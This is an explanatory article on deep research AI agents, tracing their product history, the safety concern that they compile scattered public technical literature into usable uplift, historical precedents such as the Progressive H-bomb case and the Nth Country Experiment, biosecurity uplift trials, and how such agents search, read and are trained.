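# Deep research agents and the compiling of scattered technical literature

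## What is a deep research agent, and why does it matter to safety?

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans its research, searches and reads many sources over many steps, and writes a structured report with links to those it cites. The user asks a question in ordinary language and waits anywhere from a couple of minutes to half an hour for the report. Google released the first well-known deep research product in December 2024. Its main competitors followed within months, and by autumn 2026 general-purpose AI models routinely ran long searches and wrote up the results.

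A deep research run in ChatGPT takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). A sidebar shows the agent's steps and sources, and the user can leave and return when notified. The agent can draw on hundreds of web pages, images and PDF files, backtrack when a line of search yields nothing useful, and run short programs to analyse data or plot a graph. Google's agent starts with a plan, which the user edits or approves. It then searches, uses what it finds to start a new search, and repeats this several times before it writes, according to Google product director Citron (2024) in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

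### How it differs from search and chat

A deep research agent differs from a search engine or a simpler chatbot mainly in that it can act on what it has just read. A search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the reading to the user. A chatbot that answers from memory relies on its training, which may be out of date, and gives the user no source to check. A chatbot that runs one search has sources, but only the ones that search returned. Suppose the first page mentions an older name for the same phenomenon, and the best papers all use the older name. A deep research agent can then search again under that name, which a chatbot limited to one search can't do.

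OpenAI compared deep research with GPT-4o, its general chat model of the time, by giving both the same prompt. The prompt asked for smartphone statistics and interest in language learning across twenty countries, with advice on where to launch a translation app. GPT-4o's response included a warning that the data were hard to compile, a list of the countries, and a few global and national figures. Deep research produced a table with entries for every country. The table is weaker than it looks because several entries are estimates, and the language-learning column mixes surveys with different questions and uses one European average for Germany, France and Italy.

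More steps do not guarantee a better answer either. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) summarises an October 2026 test in which the podcaster Mikah Sargent asked several assistants about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento home. ChatGPT's ordinary web search took two and a half minutes, cited 12 sources and got all the key facts on rebates and tax credits right. Its deep research mode took four minutes, cited 7 sources and got the tax credit wrong. One question is not enough to rank products, but the result is a good reason to define these agents by their procedure and judge the quality of their reports separately. An ordinary search that spends over two minutes on a dozen sources is also no longer doing much less than the early deep research products did.

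### From separate products to an ordinary function

Five companies announced such products in a little over four months. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the third. The programmer and blogger Willison wrote in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research* (2025) that all three products "do effectively the same thing", which is to collect information from many websites and turn it into a report using a model that can take in very long texts. Perplexity's version was the first with a free tier (Engadget, *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too*). Elon Musk's company xAI called its DeepSearch "our first agent" in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). Anthropic was last, and its *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes a feature that searches the user's own email and documents as well as the web.

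| Announced | Product | Typical wait | Access at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Google, Deep Research in Gemini | A few minutes | Gemini Advanced subscribers | Citron |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research in ChatGPT | 5 to 30 minutes | Pro subscribers, up to 100 queries a month | OpenAI |
| 14 February 2025 | Perplexity, Deep Research | 2 to 4 minutes | Everyone, with 5 free queries a day | Engadget |
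| 19 February 2025 | xAI, DeepSearch in Grok 3 | No figure given | Premium+ subscribers of the social network X | xAI |
| 15 April 2025 | Anthropic, Research in Claude | Minutes | Max, Team and Enterprise plans in three countries | Anthropic |

Open-weight systems also appeared, such as Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025. Anyone can download these models' parameters and run them on their own hardware, so no company sees the queries or can withdraw the tool.

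These products began to merge with general assistants almost at once. In May 2025 Willison (2025) noted that Claude's standard web search had gained "light Research functionality" and now adjusted its depth to the question. That July OpenAI combined deep research with Operator, an agent that clicks and types on websites, in a single system (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). In February 2026 ChatGPT's deep research mode moved to GPT-5.2, a general model, according to TechCity's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2*. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI shut down o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, the two specialised models it had been selling to software developers. OpenAI's list of withdrawn models, *Deprecations*, names the general model gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute for each.

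Google still sells research agents as separate products, but they too run on a general model. Haas and Tadepalli (2026) introduced two agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Deep Research Max*. One is quick and cheap, and the other uses more time and computing power to produce a fuller report. The two Google managers also said that such reports serve as the first step in longer automated jobs (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In those jobs, another program may read the report.

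By October 2026, deep research was barely noticeable as a separate feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that month describe GPT-6 starting an answer while it is still using its tools, and GPT-6 Pro having several agents work on different parts of a task at once. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's workspace for longer tasks, a user can type "@Deep Research" or ask for it in words. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity still have the named mode, mostly as a way to request a longer run.

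In February 2025 OpenAI could limit AI-written literature reviews by limiting access to one product, but a company that wanted to do the same in late 2026 would have to restrict its general model.

### The safety concepts

Deep research agents are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and they can enable harm using only public information. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the example of personal privacy. Someone's address, hobby and relative's name may each be public and reveal little, but together they can give an unexpectedly full picture of that person's life. An agent that gathers scattered facts for a market analyst can also gather them for a stalker. The harm here comes from compilation, which means finding scattered pieces of public knowledge and joining them into one usable account.

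A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the system card for deep research on 25 February 2025, 23 days after the first subscribers got access and the same day it gave access to the much larger group on its Plus plan.

Uplift is what a person can do with an AI system beyond what the same person could do without it. It depends on who the person is and what other resources they have. A summary of an encyclopedia article gives almost no uplift to someone with a web browser, but a sound synthesis of forty papers from three disciplines may give them a lot.

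A tool can provide uplift while failing at the task as a whole. OpenAI's launch examples include a question from a researcher who wanted to start measuring how glassy polymers, a class of hard plastics, take up mixtures of gases. The agent searched repeatedly, opened an open-access article, looked for readable copies of older work, and wrote an explanation of the standard model, with its equations and weaknesses. For each gas $i$ in a mixture, the model gives the amount taken up as

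$$q_i = D_i P_i + V_i \cdot \frac{a_i P_i}{1 + \sum_j a_j P_j}$$

where $P_i$ is the partial pressure of the gas and $D_i$, $V_i$ and $a_i$ are constants that a laboratory obtains by testing that gas alone. The first term describes gas dissolving in the plastic. The second describes gas filling microscopic voids, and because the sum in the denominator runs over every gas present, adding a second gas leaves less room for the first. The report also included a warning: different sets of constants can fit the single-gas data almost equally well and still predict markedly different results for the mixture.

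OpenAI put the time saved at four hours. The agent did most of the desk work but failed at the whole task, which was to get a measurement working in the researcher's laboratory. It built no apparatus, and its own warning implies that somebody has to measure real mixtures before trusting the formula. A test that recorded only whether the measurement ended up working would have scored the agent at zero and ignored the time saved.

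Developers' safety policies turn such differences into decisions by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's July 2025 system card, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This threshold concerns uplift, or what a novice can do with the model's help, so a model could cross it without being able to carry out the whole task alone.

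Below the threshold, a developer can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause or enable serious harm. In the deep research system card, OpenAI concluded that the agent "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear and radiological weapons. It also said that it had tested the agent without classified information and so could not assess certain steps. Any inability argument is only as strong as the tests behind it. If the tests measure whether a model can finish a dangerous task, a model that only shortens the task for a person can still be judged safe.

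### What is at stake

Much hazardous knowledge is public but scattered, and finding, reading and reconciling it has always taken time and training. That difficulty has offered some protection against misuse, but it may not if a deep research agent can do the same work quickly and without expert help.

Even an excellent agent may matter little if reading is a small part of a project's effort. Let $s$ be the share of the total effort that goes into literature work, and let $f$ be the fraction of that work an agent takes over. The effort that remains is $1 - sf$. With $f = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, only 28% of the original effort is left. With the same agent and $s = 0.1$, 91% is left. Effort is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A step that a person cannot perform, for lack of materials or manual skill, still blocks the project however short the reading becomes. An error stated confidently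 in the compiled report can also add work, as happened on a small scale in the heat pump test.

Most of the evidence on these points comes from biology. OpenAI explains in the deep research system card that it concentrates on chemical and biological threats because they have the "lowest barriers to entry" of any area of catastrophic risk. It lists six chemical and biological evaluations, most of them about biology, and two for nuclear and radiological threats. Nuclear weapons require fissile material and industrial facilities that are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide, so help with the literature removes less of the difficulty. Results from biology are therefore weak evidence about fields where materials are the main obstacle. OpenAI advised preparing for a world in which the "informational barriers" to biological and chemical threats are drastically lower, for example by strengthening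 physical security for the materials.

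## Why was scattered technical literature thought to be a barrier?

Scattered literature is public knowledge on one problem that is spread over many papers, fields, languages and document types. Any protection it gives against misuse comes from the time and trained labor needed to compile it. Before AI systems could do this, it took trained people months. In medicine, where researchers have measured the time, teams of about five people took more than a year on average to find, sort and combine the published studies on one question.

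### The parts of the work

Suppose an archivist wants to know how long a collection of acetate film from the 1950s will last. Archivists call the decay of this film "vinegar syndrome" because of its smell. Chemists who study the same reaction write about the hydrolysis of cellulose acetate, so an archivist who searches only for "vinegar syndrome" will miss much of their work. People need some knowledge of a field to know which terms to search for.

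Some of the best evidence may be in a manufacturer's technical bulletin, a thesis or the proceedings of a small conference, which journal databases often leave out. Even when the archivist knows an item exists, getting a copy may take a subscription, a library request or a letter to the author. The archivist may then have trouble reading it, because it relies on the mathematics of reaction rates or is in Japanese.

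The sources will also disagree. Laboratories can estimate the life of film by heating samples for weeks and extrapolating to room temperature, but their estimates may not match what archivists see on their shelves, so somebody has to judge which to trust. Finally, the archivist has to combine the findings, for example by using a reaction rate from one paper and storage records from another to get an estimate that neither contains.

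Experts do all this much faster because they already know the vocabulary and which laboratories do careful work. The barrier is therefore highest for outsiders. They are also the people who matter most for policies such as OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, which concerns help to novices.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The best measurements come from systematic reviews, which aim to find every relevant study on a question using a method fixed in advance. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 reviews of medical treatments. The reviews took an average of 67.3 weeks from registered start to publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks, and involved an average of five people. Their searches returned between 27 and 92,020 studies, and the median review included less than 1% of the studies its search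 found.

Elapsed time overstates the labour, since academics fit reviews around other jobs and journals take months to publish. Borah and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of working time, based on time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company. The median review took 1,110 hours, or about 28 forty-hour weeks, and the total ranged from 216 to 2,518 hours. The usual cost estimate comes from Michelson and Reuter (2019), and *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* gives it as more than $140,000 per review.

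Finding the right search terms takes up little of this work. *It takes longer than you think* reports a survey of 185 medical librarians, who spent an average of 26.9 hours on their standard tasks for a review, mostly developing a search and translating it for different databases. That is between 2% and 3% of the 1,110 hours, although the two figures come from different sets of reviews. Specialists could reduce this time further without AI. *Evaluation of a new method for librarian‐mediated literature searches for systematic reviews* reports a median of 60 minutes to create a search with a specialist method, compared with 12.8 hours in earlier time studies.

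Most of the hours in a systematic review come after the search. According to *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (2021), the most resource-intensive tasks are managing the project, selecting studies, extracting their data and appraising their quality. The search takes a small share of the hours but can still decide the result, because a review that starts with the wrong search terms misses the right papers.

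Reviewers underestimate how long reviews take. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports that reviewers of animal studies forecast a median of 6.8 months but took a median of 11.5 months to submit their review to a journal. At Cochrane, a large organisation that relies mainly on volunteer health professionals, the median time from protocol to published review was 2.4 years, according to *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing*.

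These figures are better evidence of which tasks take up the time than of how many hours a malicious reader would need, which none of them estimates well. A systematic review has to be exhaustive, and two people often do the same extraction independently to catch errors. Someone who wants one method that works could need less time, because they can stop at the first adequate source. But medical reviewers start with a narrow question and databases built for their field. A problem that crosses several fields has no such index, and a lone outsider has no librarian to help, so the work could also take longer.

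### Undiscovered public knowledge

Sometimes a useful conclusion follows from published findings but appears in no paper. Nobody has drawn it because the people who know one half of the findings do not read the other half. The information scientist Don Swanson coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for such conclusions.

Swanson's best-known case, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and affects how blood vessels constrict. A separate group reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too much. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson read both and proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, which neither group had suggested.

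*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general procedure for finding a link $B$ between a treatment $A$ and a condition $C$. The searcher collects titles about $A$ and titles about $C$ from MEDLINE, a medical database, and lists the terms that appear in both sets. Each shared term is a possible $B$. If one literature shows that $A$ affects $B$ and the other shows that $B$ affects $C$, then $A$ may affect $C$. In the Raynaud's case, the shared terms were the properties of blood and blood vessels.

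No one could compare the literature of every pair of specialties. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ specialties, so a thousand specialties give 499,500 pairs. People therefore found links between specialties only when they already suspected one or happened to read widely.

The inference produces a hypothesis, which can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. The effect of $A$ on $B$ may be too small to matter, or some other process may cancel it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a randomised trial with 32 patients. In the fish oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, cold no longer caused an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, against 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help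 patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. This small trial partly confirmed a hypothesis that a non-physician had reached by reading.

Checking papers one at a time therefore cannot catch every risk of misuse, because two harmless papers can jointly imply something hazardous, and a reviewer who sees only one of them has no reason to object. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists viruses as weapons among the subjects to which Swanson himself applied the approach, alongside migraine and magnesium.

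### Compilation as a security risk

US classification rules contain almost the same idea. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. In Swanson's notation, $AB$ and $BC$ could each stay public while a document that stated $AC$ became secret. The added relationship had to meet the ordinary standard for classification, which meant that officials had to expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe that damage.

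The order covered only information that the US government owned, produced or controlled, so officials could not use it to stop a private person from compiling the same facts from library books. The rule is still good evidence that officials regarded compilation as a hazard.

#### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government went to court under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on nuclear weapons whoever produces it. It wanted to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland, who said that all of his information came from unclassified sources. The government argued that it could censor even public information if that information became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine argued that any diligent seeker could find the same material.

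Robert Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction in March. He reasoned in part that compiling the information took skill, because Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the millions of people who could see the photograph could have done the calculation.

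Warren worried that the article could help a medium-sized country move faster toward a hydrogen bomb by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". In today's terms, he was describing uplift from saved time. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that took a large industrial base and a team of scientists. But he also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so the ruling does not settle whether compiling purely public facts would have justified an injunction.

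The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. In September the Madison Press Connection printed another classified letter on the subject. The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

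The affair suggests that one successful compiler who publishes can remove the barrier of scattering for everyone else, because copying a finished compilation takes far less work than making one. The Federation of American Scientists expected the problem to spread beyond nuclear weapons. Its brief to the court warned that recombinant DNA research might someday produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

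#### The Nth Country Experiment

Twelve years before the injunction, the US government had finished testing directly how far a capable reader could get with open literature. In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources alone. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry at the time about how many more countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified documents, describes the participants and the rules. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the project, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's reaction could not reveal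 that they were on the right track.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It succeeded, but took about three years of part-time work, or three person-years of labour. After the physicists' final briefing, a veteran weapons designer told them that their design would have worked. In a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) told a colleague that the results had some fairly serious implications and that the briefing was worth attending.

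People have read the result in opposite ways. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the experiment as an official study whose conclusion was that there were "essentially no secrets left" in designing nuclear weapons. On that reading, secrecy about design gave little protection by 1967, and hiding public papers would have been pointless.

The details also support a more cautious reading. Asked at a later briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use the unclassified reports in the laboratory's library and have unclassified calculations run on its computers. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Frank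 added that most technical people thought "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult" than handing over a few pages. Part of that difficulty is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and seldom fully write down.

Three years of work by excellent physicists is a trivial expense for a government but a serious one for a small group. For a government, the design was also a tiny part of the job. The experiment's report includes an estimate that the facility to make the weapon's material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. If that means 300 people, the entire design effort equals 1% of the facility's labour for one year. An agent that did all the reading would therefore have saved a government very little.

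Energy Department reviewers nevertheless withheld the experiment's whole bibliography when they declassified the report, according to the National Security Archive. Every item in it was open literature. Like the officials who classified the Argonne letter, the reviewers treated knowing which public documents to read as sensitive in itself.

### The view that anyone can search

The opposing view is that public information cannot be much of a barrier, because anyone who wants it can look it up. The magazine's "diligent seeker" argument was an early version. Search engines made the argument stronger, and by the 2020s people commonly argued that an AI model adds no risk by repeating information that is already on the internet. The argument holds only if the hazardous information is public and ordinary people can find and use it by searching.

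Recent work gives some support to the first. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 biology preprints, papers posted online without waiting for a journal, from the server bioRxiv for 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter based on official lists of sensitive research kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent filtered papers three times each, from 0 to 5 on seventeen criteria. It gave 232 papers an average of at least 3 on one or more criteria. If the rest of the filtered papers resembled these, about 1% of all the preprints would qualify.

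That percentage is very rough. When Sharma and colleagues had a second model score the same papers, its average score was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's, so the number of flagged papers depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1's repeated runs did not agree closely enough to meet the usual standard of reliability on any of the seventeen criteria, and no large group of human experts checked the results. The abstracts also leave out the methods sections and supplements, where most of the technical detail would be. The study does show that papers on sensitive topics are openly available, but it does not indicate that any one of them would be enough to cause harm. Finding fragments in one paper in a hundred is consistent with a scattered literature, but it leaves open whether an ordinary searcher could put the fragments together.

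Two trials from January 2024 bear on that second condition, and people have often cited them as evidence that AI added little to what the internet already offered. Both compared AI users with an internet-only control group, which could search the web but not use AI. The trials are now out of date because they tested chatbots from 2023 and came almost a year before the first well-known deep research product.

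The first came from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had twelve teams of three play attackers and write plans for one of four fictional scenarios. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

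The RAND trial had only four unaided teams and eight aided ones, so it could detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations, which would mean that nearly every aided team beat the average unaided one. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The experts also judged none of the plans viable, including those from the internet-only teams, which had weeks to search. This is some evidence against the claim that anyone can search. The trial suggests that the chatbots of 2023 did not remove the barrier, and it gives no reason to think that the barrier was absent.

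*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports on a larger trial by OpenAI, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts in that half got a research version that answered risky questions directly. Participants wrote answers to tasks that covered the main stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored them out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, while completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

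The scores suggested a small benefit, but 25 people in each arm were too few to confirm or exclude it. Experts gained more than students, but they also used the less restricted model, so the trial can't separate the effects of expertise and fewer refusals. Like RAND, OpenAI tested written answers, not laboratory work. Later studies, including one of novices in 2026, used newer models.

The main limitation of OpenAI's trial for the question of scattered literature is that its participants used GPT-4 without web browsing. The model could explain a concept or suggest a search term from its training, but it could not open a paper, follow its references or compare it with another. Participants in both arms still had to do this themselves.

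## How does an agent find, read and combine its sources?

A deep research agent searches and reads in a loop, revising its plan after each round until it has enough to write a report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers, describes research agents as converging on this design.

### The loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. When the model writes a request for a search, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe this text as a record that grows with every turn. It starts with the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's question. If $C_t$ is the record at turn $t$, the next one is

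$$C_{t+1} = C_t + y_t + O_t$$

where $y_t$ is what the model wrote at that turn, $O_t$ is what the tools returned, and the plus signs mean adding text to the end. Each $y_t$ is either another request for a tool or the final answer. Apart from its training, the model has nothing else to go on. If the scaffold drops a fact from $C_t$ to save space, the model has to find it again.

Suppose the archivist with the 1950s acetate film asks an agent how to slow the film's decay. Archive manuals, patents, chemistry papers and theses may help.

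### Clarifying and planning

*Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of systems and finds three ways they begin a task. OpenAI's agent asks the user questions before it plans. Google's first proposes a plan for the user to approve. Most others, including Grok, plan directly from the prompt.

The agent could help the archivist more by asking a few questions first. If the archive has no cold store, advice about freezing is useless. If the film already smells of vinegar, acid is building up in it, so the archivist needs advice on decaying film. An agent that doesn't ask has to guess or cover every case.

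The plan might have five parts: why the film decays, how temperature and humidity affect the rate, whether anything can remove the acid, how to test a reel's condition, and what archives do in practice. The agent can change this plan as it reads. Huang and colleagues contrast such agents with systems that run a fixed series of stages and must be redesigned for each kind of task.

### Searching

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents tended to open with long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic's engineers instructed them to start with short, broad queries and then narrow down. "Cellulose acetate degradation" is a reasonable broad query, but the same plastic is used in textile fibres, cigarette filters and liquid crystal screens, according to *Composition of the white precipitate formed on the surface*. The agent can add "motion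 picture film" to exclude most results about those other uses. It can also search for terms it finds in the first results, such as "deacetylation" and "triacetyl cellulose".

Some search tools match meaning as well as words. CORE, the scaffold that Vuong and colleagues built, cuts every document into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. CORE does the same to the query and takes the 300 closest passages. A second model then compares the query with each passage token by token and gives the passage the score

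$$s(q,p) = \sum_i \max_j \, h_i \cdot v_j$$

where $h_i$ represents the $i$-th token of the query and $v_j$ the $j$-th token of the passage. For each token of the query, the tool takes the best match anywhere in the passage, and then it adds up these matches. The agent receives one short snippet from each of the ten best passages.

With a tool like this, a query about a vinegar smell can return a passage about the release of acetic acid. This makes scattered literature easier to find for outsiders who do not know its vocabulary, but only if the tool has indexed it.

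### Opening and reading documents

Huang and colleagues describe two ways to reach documents. An agent can use an API, a direct connection between programs, to query a search engine or a database of papers quickly and cheaply, but it can miss text that appears only after a click or a login. The agent can instead use a browser to scroll, click, fill in forms and download PDFs, but this is slower and more error-prone. The archivist's agent may need a browser to find a patent in an interactive database. Neither method can retrieve a paper that the archivist has no subscription for, or a thesis that exists only on a library shelf.

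*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists five tools for Alibaba's agent: web search, Google Scholar, a page reader, a file reader and a Python interpreter for calculations. An agent with good tools can still choose poor sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents favored content farms (sites written to rank highly in search engines) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

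After finding a promising document, the agent has to decide how much of it to read. Suppose a snippet from *Decision making based on hybrid modeling approach applied to cellulose acetate* mentions that placing an adsorbent, a material that traps the acid, in the film's box affects the decay. In CORE, the agent can ask for more from the same paper, and the scaffold returns the passage that best fits the request and the passage before it.

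### Taking notes and noticing gaps

The text an agent reads soon fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Alibaba's team limited the window to 128,000 tokens in their tests. When Vuong and colleagues ran the Tongyi model in a version of its own scaffold, search calls returned an average of about 15,000 tokens, so the ninth call would overflow a window of that size.

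Developers deal with limited context windows in three ways, according to Huang and colleagues. They use models with longer windows, compress what the agent has read, or save results in outside files that the agent can consult later. Tongyi's agent can work from a running report. At each step, the model receives only the question, the latest report, and its last action and result. It then rewrites the report. This lets a run continue almost indefinitely, but the model loses anything left out of the report. If the report gives a rate of decay but omits the humidity at which chemists measured it, the final advice may be wrong even though the agent opened the right paper.

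An agent can find what is missing by comparing its notes with its plan. *Adsorption of Acetic Acid Vapors by Inorganic–Organic Nano Materials* explains that heat, moisture and acidity speed up the decay, which releases more acid and so speeds itself up. After reading this, the agent should look up how much acid old film gives off in an ordinary storeroom. *A quantitative study of acetic acid emissions from historical cellulose acetate* sets out to measure emissions under standard museum conditions, and its introduction states that nobody had yet studied them in quantitative detail. Earlier archive manuals could not have used such measurements, so the agent has a reason to look for newer work.

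The agent can then use the study's reference list to find the older chemistry, and search for later papers that cite the study. Following citations often finds papers that a keyword search misses, because scientists cite work that uses different terms from their own.

### Combining findings and resolving conflicts

Some of the archivist's answer may not be in any document. Suppose a chemistry paper gives the activation energy $E$ of the decay, a measure of how strongly its rate depends on temperature, as 90 kilojoules per mole. An archive manual describes a cold store at 5 °C, and the archivist's film is in a room at 20 °C. The agent can compare the two places with the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate $k$ of a reaction to absolute temperature:

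$$\frac{k_{20}}{k_{5}} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{R}\left(\frac{1}{278} - \frac{1}{293}\right)\right] \approx 7$$

$R$ is the gas constant, and 278 and 293 are the two temperatures in kelvins. The film would decay about seven times more slowly in the cold store. This small example of compilation has the usual weakness of assuming that nothing else differs between the two places. Film that has already built up acid will also decay faster than the paper's samples did.

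The agent may do better to look for work that already combines the pieces. The hybrid model in *Decision making based on hybrid modeling approach applied to cellulose acetate* starts from the chemistry of pure cellulose diacetate and adjusts it to fit ageing tests on film with softening additives. It then uses the film's type and date of manufacture, the reading from an acid test strip, and the storage conditions. Film makers also used triacetate, a related plastic, so the agent should still check that a model built on diacetate applies to the archivist's reels.

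Sources can also contradict each other on simple facts. *Adsorption of Acetic Acid Vapors by Inorganic–Organic Nano Materials* dates polyester's replacement of acetate film from the 1950s. *Interactions Between Polyethyleneimine Xerogels and Acetic Acid Vapor from Degraded Cellulose Acetate* places it, as a gradual change, in the 1960s and 1970s. Both can be right if polyester arrived in the 1950s and took two decades to displace acetate. The practical advice for an archivist is to check what each reel is made of. An agent that read only one of the papers would have no reason to give that advice.

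### Writing and citing

Once the agent has gathered enough material, it writes the report. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent then reads the report and the documents to decide where each citation belongs. The archivist can use these citations to check a claim. But a citation added after the writing shows only that the citation agent judged the source to fit the sentence. The sentence may not have come from that source, and the source may not support it. Reports do contain such errors.

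### How models learn to browse

OpenAI trained its deep research model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to the deep research system card, OpenAI created new browsing datasets for this training. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A second model, which reasoned step by step, graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

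A question with a known answer might ask which government first reported decay in triacetate film (India's). A rubric for the archivist's question might give credit for explaining the effect of humidity, separating new film from decaying film, and citing measurements. Questions with known answers are easier to grade, but rubrics come closer to measuring what users want from a report.

OpenAI gives little more detail than that, but *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* gives much more. Alibaba's team started with a general open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and trained it further on a large number of machine-written examples of planning and tool use. The model then learned to imitate successful research runs by other models. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

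Hard research questions with known answers are rare, so the team generated them. Its software followed links between facts on the web to build a network, wrote a question about part of the network, and then made the clues vaguer. A question about a named chemist might become one about a scientist who worked in a certain country and studied a certain plastic.

The model tried each question several times. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

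$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_k$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets $+0.75$, each failure gets $-0.25$, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing. The team therefore removed questions that were too easy or too hard, and kept replacing questions as the model improved. It concluded that good data and a stable training environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

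Rewarding a model for correct answers teaches it to find facts and may also improve its reports, though the second effect is less certain. *SearchArt* (2026) offers some evidence for it. Extra training raised a search agent's score by 12.29 points on Chinese web questions and by 7.85 points on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. Other developers reward report writing directly. *HyWe* (2026) reports that QUEST-35B learned from tree-structured rubrics.

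General models have since overtaken the first specialised ones. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, OpenAI's original deep research agent scored 51.5%. *SearchArt* lists 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A lead agent with parallel searchers

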